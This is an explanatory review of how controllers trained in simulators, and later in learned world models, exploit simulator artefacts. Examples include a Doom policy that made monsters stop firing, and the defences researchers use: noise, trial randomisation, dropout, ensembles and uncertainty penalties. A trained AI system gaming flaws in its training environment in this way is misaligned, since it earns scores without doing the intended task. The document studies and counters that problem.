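Every exact turn preserves $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 45 degrees, $\tan\alpha$ is below one, so any difference in starting position shrinks at each wall and the robot settles into a closed loop. At 20 degrees in a 50 cm room, a robot that starts 45 cm along one wall is within 2 mm of its final loop after five more walls. A different starting direction produces a loop with a different tilt.

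About half of all starting directions from the centre of this room lead to such a loop. From the other half, the robot shuttles between two opposite walls and scores worse because it has to turn more. In the runs without noise, the team saw similar "hit or miss" strategies that scored very well or very badly depending on where a trial began. Two trials per evaluation are too few to eliminate these strategies, because one that works from half of all starts succeeds in both trials a quarter of the time. With twelve trials, it would succeed in all of them only once in about 4,000 evaluations.

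Random errors during the trial break the loop. If each ninety-degree turn is off by about 3 degrees and nothing corrects the errors, the robot's direction is typically off by 15 degrees after 25 turns. To keep scoring well, a controller has to react to the walls it meets. The evolved behaviours fit this explanation, though the numbers are small. Four of the five obstacle avoiders evolved without noise turned or looped in only one direction, compared with one of the five evolved with observed noise and three of those evolved with double noise.

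Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz had found much the same in a simulator-only experiment in 1990. They evolved rules for steering an aircraft away from a missile, with twenty runs per condition. When every missile started at the same distance and speed and aimed straight at the aircraft, the learner could exploit the regularity, for instance by timing a turn to a fixed number of steps. Varying those starting conditions made the rules work in a much wider range of situations. But rules evolved with varied starts and perfect sensors still did poorly when the sensors became noisy.

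### A light seeker that needed the extra noise

By contrast, one light seeker evolved with double noise came close to the best possible behaviour in simulation, though somewhat erratically, and scored seven for behaviour. On the real robot it was useless and scored two for correspondence, the lowest mark in the experiment.

The controller used two light sensors, one on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. This is a standard way to steer towards a light. If the lamp is to the left, the left sensor gets more light and speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left. But when the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only barely lit. The network sorted each reading into bands, and both fell into the lowest band, which gave no forward drive.

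In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings out of the lowest band at once. Both wheels then turned and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so this seldom happened. The real Khepera jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

This depends sharply on the noise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reading has to rise by two units to leave the lowest band, and the real noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Each sensor's reading then leaves the band in 2.3% of time steps. If the two sensors err independently, both readings leave it together about once every 190 seconds. If the simulator has twice the noise, each reading leaves the band in 16% of steps, and both do so together about once every 4 seconds. The simulated robot would get about five pushes forward in a twenty-second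 trial, while the real robot would usually get none.

The surplus noise was itself a simulator artefact. The controller could not predict individual errors, but their typical size was the same in every trial, so evolution could produce behaviour that depended on it. Random values can therefore block one exploit and support another if their distribution never changes. A designer can prevent this by varying the noise level between trials, because a controller that needs a lot of noise will then stall in the low-noise trials. Jakobi made it a general rule to randomly vary between trials any simulator feature that a controller should not rely on.

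### A homing task with high and low noise

A Khepera experiment in 1998 already included redrawing between trials. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth simulated a robot with a limited battery, which recharged instantly when the robot crossed a black patch of floor in one corner. A light marked that corner. The robot earned points for speed and distance from walls. It earned none for recharging, but a robot that recharged ran longer and so could score more.

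In the high-noise condition, the program added errors to the sensors, the robot's position and its turns during each trial. Between trials it changed the size of the arena, the size of the charging patch, the light sensors' field of view and the noise levels themselves. The low-noise condition had almost no noise within trials and no changes between them.

The high-noise and low-noise controllers scored equally well in simulation. The high-noise controllers also worked on real Khepera robots without adjustment, though they occasionally collided with obstacles, but the low-noise controllers did not transfer well.

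Seth examined six robots of each kind in simulation to find out why. The low-noise robots drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which periodically brought them back to the charging patch if the arena stayed predictable. They drove the same way after he removed the light or the charging patch. The high-noise robots circled when the light was missing, and when the patch was missing they searched the corner where it should have been. After he removed the walls, the low-noise robot he tested reached the charging patch only once in a series of attempts, while the high-noise robot did considerably better.

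The low-noise strategy resembles the ninety-degree loop, because both rely on a route that works only if it comes out the same each time, instead of on information about the surroundings. The jittering light seeker depended on noise, but none of the high-noise controllers is reported to have done so. This may be because the noise level changed between trials, but the experiment can't confirm it, since the high-noise condition also included noise within trials.

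High noise also sped up evolution, which seems to conflict with the 1995 experiment. Jakobi and colleagues thought that double noise hindered evolution in that experiment because the same network could score very differently in two identical evaluations. The difference may be partly because Seth averaged twelve trials per evaluation instead of two, which cuts the random scatter in a score by a factor of about 2.4. He suggested informally that noise also made the simple strategy of turning at walls unrewarding, so evolution no longer got stuck on it.

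### Sensors that err together

The 1995 simulator gave each sensor errors of the right size but did not model their pattern in detail. In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, Meeden (1998) placed two light sensors an inch apart, powered them from separate batteries, and recorded them every second for a minute. Their readings often rose and fell together. The correlation was 98% in a darkened room, 76% with the overhead lights on, 85% with a bulb two feet away, and 5% with the bulb one foot away.

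Correlation between sensor errors can matter as much as their size. In the invented example of the light seeker, two independent sensors with realistic noise both left the lowest band at the same time about once every 190 seconds. If their errors always coincided, this would happen about once every 4 seconds, almost as often as with independent sensors that had twice the noise. A simulator with the right amount of noise but the wrong correlation could therefore mislead a learner just as one with too much noise could.

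To imitate the real sensors, Meeden added one random error that all the light sensors shared and another that each sensor had to itself. If the shared error ranges over $\pm d$ and the individual error over $\pm i$, with every value equally likely, the correlation between two sensors is

$$\rho=\frac{d^2}{d^2+i^2}$$

She then evolved controllers that kept a Khepera turned towards a lamp while the program knocked it off target every five steps. One version of the simulator gave each sensor independent errors of up to 5%. The other split the 5% into 3% shared and 2% individual, which makes the correlation between the sensors' errors 69%. She evolved the controllers in simulation, then for five generations on the real robot, and repeated this ten times with each version.

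Performance fell sharply when the controllers first ran on the real robot, and the two versions did not differ to a statistically significant degree. After the extra evolution on the robot, the controllers from the correlated version scored 0.795 out of 1 and the others 0.763, a small but significant difference. With 10% noise, the two versions performed about equally well.

Splitting the noise also reduced it, which weakens the comparison. Two independent errors partly cancel, so each sensor's total error was about 28% smaller in the correlated version than in the other. Some of the gain may therefore have come from less noise. However, controllers trained with correlated noise at the 10% level scored slightly higher than those trained with independent noise at the 5% level (0.770 compared with 0.763), even though their noise was larger overall. This suggests that less noise doesn't explain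 the whole gain, but the difference in scores is too small to be conclusive.

### Too much noise or too little

Meeden advised designers who can't measure the real noise to guess high, because a learner may exploit regularities in the simulator that the real world lacks. The advice goes back to Grefenstette and colleagues, who found that rules evolved with noisy sensors did not perform significantly worse when the sensors became perfect.

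The Khepera scores only weakly support this advice. For obstacle avoidance, double noise gave a better average match with reality than zero noise (6.8 compared with 6.2). For light seeking it did slightly worse (5.4 compared with 5.6), but only because of the controller that jittered in front of the lamp, without which the double-noise average would be 6.25. Too much noise may be the safer mistake on average, but that controller had one of the better behaviour scores in its group, so a designer would have seen no reason in its simulated performance to keep it off the robot.

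## A maze robot and a camera robot trained in deliberately crude simulations

Choosing the right amount of noise matters less if the simulated world is different on every trial. Jakobi had helped to build the carefully measured Khepera simulator in 1995, but in 1997 he argued that a simulator could be crude as long as its designer randomised it in the right way. He called this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis and tested it on a robot in a maze and a robot with a camera.

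He wanted fast simulations that were easy to build. Floreano and Mondada had needed 65 hours to evolve obstacle avoidance over 100 generations on a real Khepera, and harder behaviours might take thousands of generations. Matarić and Cliff had warned in 1996 that accurate simulators of complex robots might not help, because they would run too slowly or take too long to design.

### What a simulation models and what it makes up

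Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the interactions between robot and surroundings that the designer models because the task needs them, such as an infrared sensor's response to a nearby wall. The implementation aspects are simulator artefacts, features with no basis in reality that a controller could come to depend on. Many are unavoidable, because a program has to produce some value even where its model has a gap.

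Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. That range belongs to the base set. The simulator must still produce a specific number, and it might always return 7 or pick any value in the range with equal probability. Unless the real sensor behaves the same way, the rule for picking the number is an implementation aspect.

Jakobi argued that a controller will transfer if it depends only on the base set and tolerates the errors in how the simulation models it. He called these properties "base set exclusive" and "base set robust", and proposed a different kind of randomisation to produce each:

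- The program varies every implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on it will fail in some trials. Evolution should then favour controllers that ignore it.
- The program varies every part of the base set slightly from trial to trial, by about as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong. A controller that copes with all these versions should also cope with the real one.

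In a draft from March 1997, Jakobi wrote that controllers that met these conditions in simulation were "guaranteed" to transfer. The published article is more cautious and treats the hypothesis as a method to judge by its results. Jakobi also concedes there that a designer can rarely ensure that all versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common, but the variation only has to make exploiting the aspect much harder than ignoring it.

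### Why the values change between trials

Jakobi redrew the properties of the simulated world, including its noise levels, at the start of each trial. He did this instead of just adding a lot of noise to every implementation aspect at every time step, because the jittering light seeker of 1995 had come to depend on constant noise of that kind. Within a trial he kept roughly the noise that real sensors have, since a controller will meet that noise on the robot too.

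Noise that changes during a trial also tends to average out, so it is a poor substitute for an error that lasts. In the maze simulation, the program gave each wheel a random speed error of up to about 1 cm per second that lasted the whole trial. These errors typically leave one wheel about 0.8 cm per second faster than the other. At its top speed of 8 cm per second, a robot that did not correct its course would curve about 5.5 cm sideways in three seconds, almost enough to hit the wall from the middle of an 18 cm corridor. If the program redrew the errors at each of the 30 time steps, they would mostly cancel, and the robot would typically drift only 1.2 cm.

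A lasting error forces the controller to use its sensors to stay in the corridor. If the simulator had redrawn the errors at every step, a controller that drove ahead without using its sensors would have had a good chance of reaching the end.

### A T-maze made of two corridors

The maze was T-shaped. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor and passed through a beam of light that shone at random from the left or the right. At the junction, it had to turn towards the side the light had come from. The light was out of sight by then, so the controller needed some form of memory as well as the ability to avoid walls.

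Jakobi simulated the T-maze by modelling only a corridor. The Khepera robot's infrared sensors can detect walls only up to about 8 cm away, so almost everywhere in the maze they give much the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. When the simulated robot had travelled far enough, the program moved it to the middle of another corridor and turned it ninety degrees, so that it faced a wall and had to go left or right. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two tables containing 152 numbers in total.

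At the junction, the simulation placed a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had the opening of the first corridor. A controller could have used the sudden appearance of this wall as a signal to turn, but the signal would never occur in the real maze. So whenever the robot's sensors came within range of that wall, the program returned maximum values in some trials, low values in others and completely random values in the rest.

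The table lists what the program redrew for each trial.

| Feature | Range | Part of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation aspect |
| Width of the corridors | 13–23 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead | Implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit section | 2–12 cm | Implementation aspect |
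| Length of the first corridor | 40–60 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | Maximum, low or random | Implementation aspect |
| Error in each wheel's speed | Up to about 1 cm per second either way | Base set |
| Distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | 7.1–10.1 cm | Base set |
| Distance below which it reads its maximum | 4.1–6.1 cm | Base set |

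The corridor's length varies between trials, which changes the time between the light and the junction. If the length were fixed, a controller could count time steps from the start and turn on schedule. The wheel errors and the random starting direction make such a schedule even less reliable.

Each evaluation averaged ten trials of 15 simulated seconds. A robot scored the distance it travelled through the corridors, plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way. Good ten-neuron controllers consistently evolved within about 1,000 generations. That took about four hours on a workstation, compared with more than 17 months of continuous running on a real robot.

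Jakobi then loaded one of these controllers onto a Khepera and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 in each of three corridor widths, with the light on each side half the time. The robot turned correctly in all 60, including the 20 in an 11 cm corridor, which left about 2.6 cm on either side of its body. No corridor in training was narrower than 13 cm.

The randomised sensors may explain why the narrow corridor caused no trouble. When the robot is in the middle of an 11 cm corridor, its centre is 5.5 cm from each wall. At that distance, the simulator's formula gives a sensor pointing straight at the wall 89% of its maximum reading with mid-range settings. In the middle of a 13 cm corridor, with the most sensitive settings, it gives 90%. Randomising both the corridor width and the sensor settings had therefore produced readings similar to those the controller would later get in the 11 cm corridor, even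 though that width was outside the simulated range.

Sixty successes in sixty trials are strong evidence that this controller worked. If the trials were independent, a controller that failed more than 5% of the time would have had less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all sixty. The result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Jakobi tested one controller and did not evolve others in the same simulation without the variation between trials. It is therefore hard to know how much of the success came from the randomness and how much from a task that a simple corridor model happened to capture well.

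### Telling a triangle from a square under flickering lights

The camera robot was a gantry at the University of Sussex. Motors moved a camera along rails above a black arena measuring 150 by 100 cm, and software made the camera respond to commands as a small wheeled robot would. A white paper triangle and a white square hung on one wall, and the robot had to approach the triangle.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task directly on the gantry, which took about 36 hours. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time, but only in certain lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds or switched on the wrong overhead lights. When the Sussex researchers then hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, which they called "disco lights", the controllers failed completely.

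Accurately modelling those lamps, the camera and the arena would have been a large project, so Jakobi modelled only what stayed true under the lamps. The camera measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 15. A pixel pointed at black wall almost always returned between 0 and 13, and one pointed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. A pixel pointed at the floor or the ceiling could return any value.

The ranges were the base set, and the pattern of values inside them was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the program chose one of three methods to generate the pattern. The last column of the table gives a shortcut that each method might have left open if used alone.

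| Pattern | How pixel values behaved | Possible shortcut if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing with time | Each pixel had its own random value, which changed every two seconds on average whatever the robot did | Detect a wall by its flicker, since black pixels vary much more than white ones |
| Changing with direction | Each pixel had its own random value, which changed only when the robot turned | Recognise a direction from its brightness on a second pass |
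| Constant | All wall pixels shared one random value and all shape pixels another, fixed for the trial | Treat any change in brightness along the wall as the edge of a shape |

A controller that compared each pixel with a threshold between 13 and 14 could work in all of them. The program also added a random error of up to 1.2 units to each pixel at every step, so a dark wall could briefly look brighter than a white shape. A controller therefore couldn't rely on a single reading near the threshold.

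Floor and ceiling pixels used the same kinds of pattern but ranged over all values from 0 to 15, which made them useless to the controller. The task didn't require Jakobi to simulate the floor accurately. Making it unreliable was easier and safer, because controllers might have evolved to rely on an imperfect model of it.

He treated the robot's mechanics as part of the base set. The gantry's mirror was warped and slightly misaligned, its rollers slid on the rails, and its drive belts were loose. He randomised the simulation to cover these faults instead of measuring them. From trial to trial the program tilted the simulated view by 1 to 8 degrees, shifted it sideways by up to 3 degrees, and moved each corner of the shapes by up to 5 cm. It also varied the robot's momentum fourfold and changed its wheel speeds by up to 0.5 cm per second.

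Each evaluation consisted of eight trials, with the triangle once on the left and once on the right for each of four starting positions. The number of trials has to be large enough to expose shortcuts. If the three patterns were equally likely, a controller that worked in only one would pass all eight trials about once in 6,600 evaluations. A controller that worked in two would pass about once in 26, often enough for a few in a population of a hundred to look perfect in any generation. Such a controller would need the same luck in the next generation to stay ahead.

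After nearly 6,000 generations, Jakobi put an evolved controller on the real gantry with the flashing lamps switched on. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with the triangle on the left. The robot turned in a tight circle, sped up when the square came into view, and drove towards the triangle once the triangle appeared.

The five failures do not point to any obvious simulator artefact. One happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no clear reason. In the other three, it missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time, though in two of those it had found the triangle on the next turn and was moving towards it.

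The new controller faced much harsher lighting, so the figures understate the contrast with the earlier 80%. But besides randomising the simulation, Jakobi used a different kind of neural network and gave evolution the equivalent of more than three years of trials, about 700 times as long as the 36 hours on the gantry. A simulator makes that extra experience possible, so it counts in favour of simulation, but not necessarily of noise.

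### What the method costs

Jakobi first rebuilt the networks and evolutionary algorithm of Harvey and colleagues so that he could compare the two methods directly. Repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and he concluded that the networks probably could not be as robust as the simulation required. The random ranges in a crude simulation have to be wide enough to include reality, and a learner may not be able to cope with ranges that wide.

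Unlike a missed artefact, this failure shows up before anyone touches a robot. Jakobi thought the hardest part of the method was identifying the implementation aspects, because most arise by accident and can be subtle. He knew about the false wall behind the Khepera because he had put it there. A designer who uses a ready-made physics engine has made few of its approximations, and could easily miss an error like the one that gave the simulated spring free energy.

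A crude simulation also restricts what a controller can learn. Evolution on a real robot can use any feature of the environment, including useful ones nobody thought of. In Jakobi's simulations, evolution could use only the base set, and if the designer had left out something essential, no controller would have solved the task. Jakobi also saw an advantage in this restriction, since it stops a controller from relying on incidental features of one room.

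Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to avoid having to list artefacts by adding noise to the controller instead of the simulator. Each time the program built a neural network from its genes, it added small random errors to the connection strengths. A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall and reach a target. Controllers evolved with these errors did better than those evolved without them when the wall's height varied at random or rose gradually, but not when it rose and fell in a regular cycle.

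Stanton then tested the controllers on ground with unpredictable friction, which they had not encountered during evolution. Those evolved without noise performed significantly worse than before, while those evolved with noise showed no significant change. A randomly chosen result from the noisy group beat one from the noise-free group about 76% of the time. But the friction test only approximated real conditions, and Stanton did not run the controllers on a robot. The method would probably also miss systematic exploits, because they do not depend on precise commands.

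### Eight legs and sixteen motors

Neither of these experiments tested much physics, because two wheels are easy to model. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi took on the harder motor problem of controlling an eight-legged robot, about 30 cm long, with two motors per leg. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back off when its bumpers or whiskers touched something.

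Jakobi's simulator did not model what happens when legs collide, pull against each other or drag the robot along on its belly, because a robot that walks well never does these things. The simulator only had to be accurate for good walking, provided that bad walking never earned a high score.

It calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up how far its four legs moved, with each leg weighted by how close it was to the ground. Suppose every leg moves 0.1 units in a time step. Two legs push the robot forwards while 80% lowered, and the other two swing the opposite way while 20% lowered. The side then moves forwards by

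$$2(0.1\times0.8)-2(0.1\times0.2)=0.12$$

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot push on the ground. But the side moves fastest, at 0.2 units, when the pushing legs are fully lowered and the returning legs are fully raised, which is also how a real robot should walk. The score also included penalties for losing balance and for letting the belly touch the ground. A learner that fully exploited this model would therefore arrive at a sensible gait.

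Reliable controllers evolved in practically every run, within about 3,500 generations. Jakobi reports that on the real robot they walked satisfactorily, turned away from objects and backed away after collisions. He calls the transfer perfect but gives no measurements, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions.

Jakobi did not randomise the robot's physics or sensors in this experiment, so its success is not evidence for noise, even though it belongs to the same line of work. The program only shuffled the order of the four situations in which it tested each controller: nothing nearby, an object on the left, an object on the right, and a collision in front. He judged that the model was already close enough for walking, where a slightly jerky or fast gait still counts as success. An early bug applied the penalty for losing balance at random, and controllers evolved with it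 still worked on the robot, but this was not a planned test.

The result therefore supports crude simulation more than randomisation. Like Sims's change to the scoring of his falling towers, it relies on making sure that unwanted behaviour brings no advantage. Jakobi acknowledges that this will not help with many robots, because a designer may not know in advance which movements will succeed, or those movements may be as hard to model as any others.

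### Adding noise or predicting where the simulator is wrong

Koos and colleagues proposed using the real robot to find where the simulator is wrong. Their transferability approach gives each controller two scores: how well it does the task in simulation, and how closely its real behaviour is likely to match its simulated behaviour. Evolution keeps the controllers with the best trade-offs between the two, so a controller whose gait does very well in simulation but is unlikely to transfer doesn't automatically displace a slower one that is more likely to.

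Measuring how closely every controller's real behaviour matches the simulation would take far too many robot trials, so the program tests only a few controllers on the robot during evolution. It uses these measurements to build a statistical model that predicts the mismatch for untested controllers from features of their simulated behaviour. If one hopping gait transfers badly, the model will predict a poor match for similar hopping gaits, and evolution will tend to move away from them even if nobody knows which part of the simulated physics was wrong.

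Koos and colleagues compared this approach with a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's minimal simulations, and with a local search that improved controllers on the robot. They used a navigation task for a small wheeled robot and a walking task for a four-legged robot with eight motors. They report that on both tasks their approach needed only about ten experiments on the physical robot to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

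A defender of noise could reply that the Khepera and gantry controllers needed no robot experiments during evolution, whereas this method needed ten. The predictions also depend on measurements of a particular robot in particular surroundings, which may no longer be a good guide if a motor wears out or the floor changes. A controller that has coped with a wide range of motors and floors may not need retraining.

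The defender could also question the comparison itself. In Jakobi's method, the designer first decides what the task needs, then makes everything else unreliable, and may have to change the learner to cope. Adding noise to an existing simulator without doing that work can fail because someone overlooked an artefact, rather than because randomness is the wrong defence.

That reply has a weakness, because it makes every failure of the method the designer's fault. One person could list and randomise the artefacts for a wheeled robot in a corridor. But if the robot walks on flexible legs and its feet slip, a short series of real trials may well reveal errors that no designer would have thought to list.

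## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

Real trials can correct a simulator, but with enough recorded experience a program can also learn the whole simulator from scratch, so nobody has to write down the physics. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of a real system. It predicts the next observation from recent observations and the latest action. If the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, the network generates whole episodes in which a policy can train without using the real system. Dharna and colleagues add that such a model can run faster than many conventional simulators because it uses software built for deep learning.

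### Why scarce data make errors easy to exploit

The equations in a physics engine apply in every state, including states that nobody has tested. A network learns only to reduce its average error on the recordings. It still makes predictions in states unlike any in the recordings, but their accuracy was not tested during training.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues explain in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) why the usual safeguard of testing a learned model on held-back recordings is not enough. Those recordings come from the same situations as the training data, whereas policy training moves towards new ones. The policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states if the model is too pessimistic about them and to seek them out if it is too optimistic. When the team trained a simulated swimming robot inside a single learned model, the score predicted by the model rose during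 policy training while the robot's actual score fell.

Errors also build up over an episode, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step magnified the existing error by 5%, a hundred steps would multiply it by about 130.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts the problem formally. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's score on the real system and $\hat J(\pi)$ its score in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

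$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{but}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real system does, with some degenerate exceptions. But a model counts as exploitable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies. Those two policies might both be poor or differ only slightly, so the proof doesn't show that training will end in a serious exploit. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model cannot cause reversals larger than a chosen size.

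### Monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy for a scenario in the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The policy had to transfer from a learned copy of the game to the original, so Doom, though itself a program, serves as the real system.

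The training data were 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned the policy, a linear function with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the learned model.

In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs in some episodes. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in certain ways. This does not happen in the real game. Random play probably contained few examples of these movements, so the network had little evidence of what should follow them.

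The policy also received the prediction network's internal memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory, and argue that this access helped the policy find actions that manipulated the model.

### Turning up the temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber's defence was to make the model's predictions more random. Their network outputs a probability distribution, built from several bell curves, and the program samples the next observation from it. Different curves can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how randomly the program samples. In the standard form of this method, a curve with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

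$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from exactly the distribution the network predicts. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcome. Raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common and widens each bell curve.

Suppose the network gives a monster a 5% chance of firing at some step. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance falls to about one in 360, and at 0.1 to about one in six trillion. At 1.15 it rises to 7.2%, and at 1.30 to 9.4%.

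Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies got almost perfect scores in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the game. At 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired whatever the policy did, so dodging earned no extra reward. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the model harder than the game, and the policy scored better in the game than it had in training.

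At a temperature of 1.30, the extra randomness began to hinder learning, because fireballs moved less predictably and a player could die for no visible reason. The resulting policy barely passed the threshold of 750, though it played more safely. The standard deviation of its scores in the game was 139, compared with 556 at 1.15.

The scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a designer could not have used them to find the best temperature. Choosing 1.15 required testing in the actual game, which is easy with Doom but could be difficult with a robot. The result may also be fragile. The reproduction notes in *world models experiments* (2018) set the temperature to 1.25, and another team that repeated the experiment could not reproduce the published temperature results.

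### Dropping random parts of the network

In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) looked for something closer to domain randomisation than using a high temperature, which only makes a single simulator noisier. A learned model has no friction coefficient to vary, so they randomly switched off some of its units, a technique known as dropout. Each pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different simulator.

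They dropped 5% of the model's units while training it, so that it learned to make sensible predictions with parts missing, and 10% while training the policy inside it. Because the dropped units changed at every time step, one generation of evolution could involve more than a million versions of the simulator.

The table shows average scores in the actual games, Doom and a car-racing game. In the racing game, random driving scores about −50.

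| How the learned simulator varied during policy training | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate variation | 849 | 399 |
| New dropout pattern at every step | 933 | 625 |
| New dropout pattern in every episode | 786 | 601 |
| Predictions averaged over ten dropout patterns | 798 | −56 |
| New pattern at every step, in a model trained without dropout | 339 | −43 |
| Small random errors added to the predictions | – | 455 |
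| Two separate models, switched between episodes | – | 398 |
| Two separate models, switched between steps | – | −78 |

Dropout helped by varying the simulator during policy training, which made up for the model's lower accuracy. In car racing, the model trained with dropout predicted held-back recordings worse than the one trained without it. A policy trained in the dropout model with every unit switched on scored −36, but switching off random units during policy training raised the score to 625. Averaging the predictions made with different units switched off lost this benefit, because the policy was again training in a single simulator.

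The randomness had to leave the task recognisable. A network trained without dropout predicted so poorly when units were dropped that the policy learned little in Doom and nothing useful in car racing. Raising the dropout rate during policy training helped only up to a point, which Wellmer and Kwok put somewhere between 10% and 20%.

The evidence is stronger for car racing than for Doom. In Doom, dropout at every step raised the score by only 84 points, and dropout that changed once per episode did worse than none. Each score also comes from the best policy that training produced, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Dropout's Doom score of 933 is below the 1,092 that Ha and Schmidhuber reported with a tuned temperature, but dropout is more general because temperature works only for networks that output probabilities.

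### Switching among several models

Another option is to train several models on the same recordings and choose among them at random. Kurutach and colleagues gave each network different starting weights and showed it the data in a different order. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so in an unfamiliar state the controller no longer has one consistent prediction to exploit.

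Their program picked a model at random for every step. Suppose one of five models is flawed, and exploiting the flaw takes ten consecutive steps in that model. If the program picks a model once per episode, the exploit works in a fifth of all episodes, which may be enough to raise the average score. If it picks again at every step, the flawed model comes up ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. In the team's comparison, picking at every step was the most robust method. Keeping one model for a whole episode still allowed overfitting, as did using the mean or median of the predictions.

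Wellmer and Kwok found the opposite when they switched between two racing models at every step. Each model had learned its own way of storing the past in an internal memory, so neither could make much use of the other's memory. The models that Kurutach and colleagues used had no such memory and worked directly from joint angles, joint velocities and body position, which have the same meaning in every model.

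Randomly switching between models does not help if they all make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same recordings. The policy can then exploit the error whichever model is drawn, as it could with the spring that always gained energy. Kurutach and colleagues therefore also collected new data. In each round, they ran the current policy for 3,000 steps in the actual environment (6,000 for a humanoid) and retrained all the models on the enlarged dataset. If the policy had moved into situations the models predicted wrongly, the new recordings would show what really happened in them. They stopped training the policy when fewer than about 70% of the models predicted further improvement.

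The team tested the method on six movement tasks in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. Performance improved as the number of models rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, especially on the harder tasks. The method matched learners that train directly in the environment while using about a hundredth of the data. It was slow, taking about 110 hours on one graphics processor for a simulated four-legged robot. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) later found that the method learned more slowly than a newer one and settled on worse policies in complex tasks.

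### Robots trained in learned simulators since 2025

Recent robot systems rely less on randomising the learned model and more on keeping the policy away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) identifies model exploitation as the way policy training in such models fails, and recommends updating the policy only where data support the model.

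Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, use disagreement among five predictions as a warning. They subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda u$$

Here $u$ is the variance of the five predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model they collided with things or failed to walk. When $\lambda$ was 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked well. The penalty needs tuning, as the temperature did in Doom. It also can't detect errors that all five predictions share, and there may be many of these because the predictions come from one network with five output branches.

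Li and colleagues then trained a walking policy entirely from data recorded on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, without a physics simulator. The policy ran on the real robot, and they believe it is the first walking policy trained this way. They support the claim with a video but give no success rate.

Other teams limit how far the model predicts ahead. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends a simulated episode early when uncertainty gets too high. It measures uncertainty either by the disagreement among five predictions or by repeating a prediction with ten dropout patterns, so dropout here detects uncertainty instead of adding variety. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores how unrealistic the generated video looks and uses the score to limit how much bad predictions influence the policy.

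Many newer systems generate video and train vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A common error in the generated video is a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) addresses this by training its video model on attempts that only just fail, then adding recordings of each improved policy to the training data.

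*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences. Its video model always keeps the first frame of an episode as a reference, which reduces drift. Some simulated episodes start just before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer prediction errors build up before it. The team also retrains the video model after the policy has improved, adding 1,000 new recordings to the original 1,500.

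For policies that had seen one demonstration per task, this raised average success on simulated manipulation tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the task environment, with the same 2,500 episodes, reached only 44.6%.

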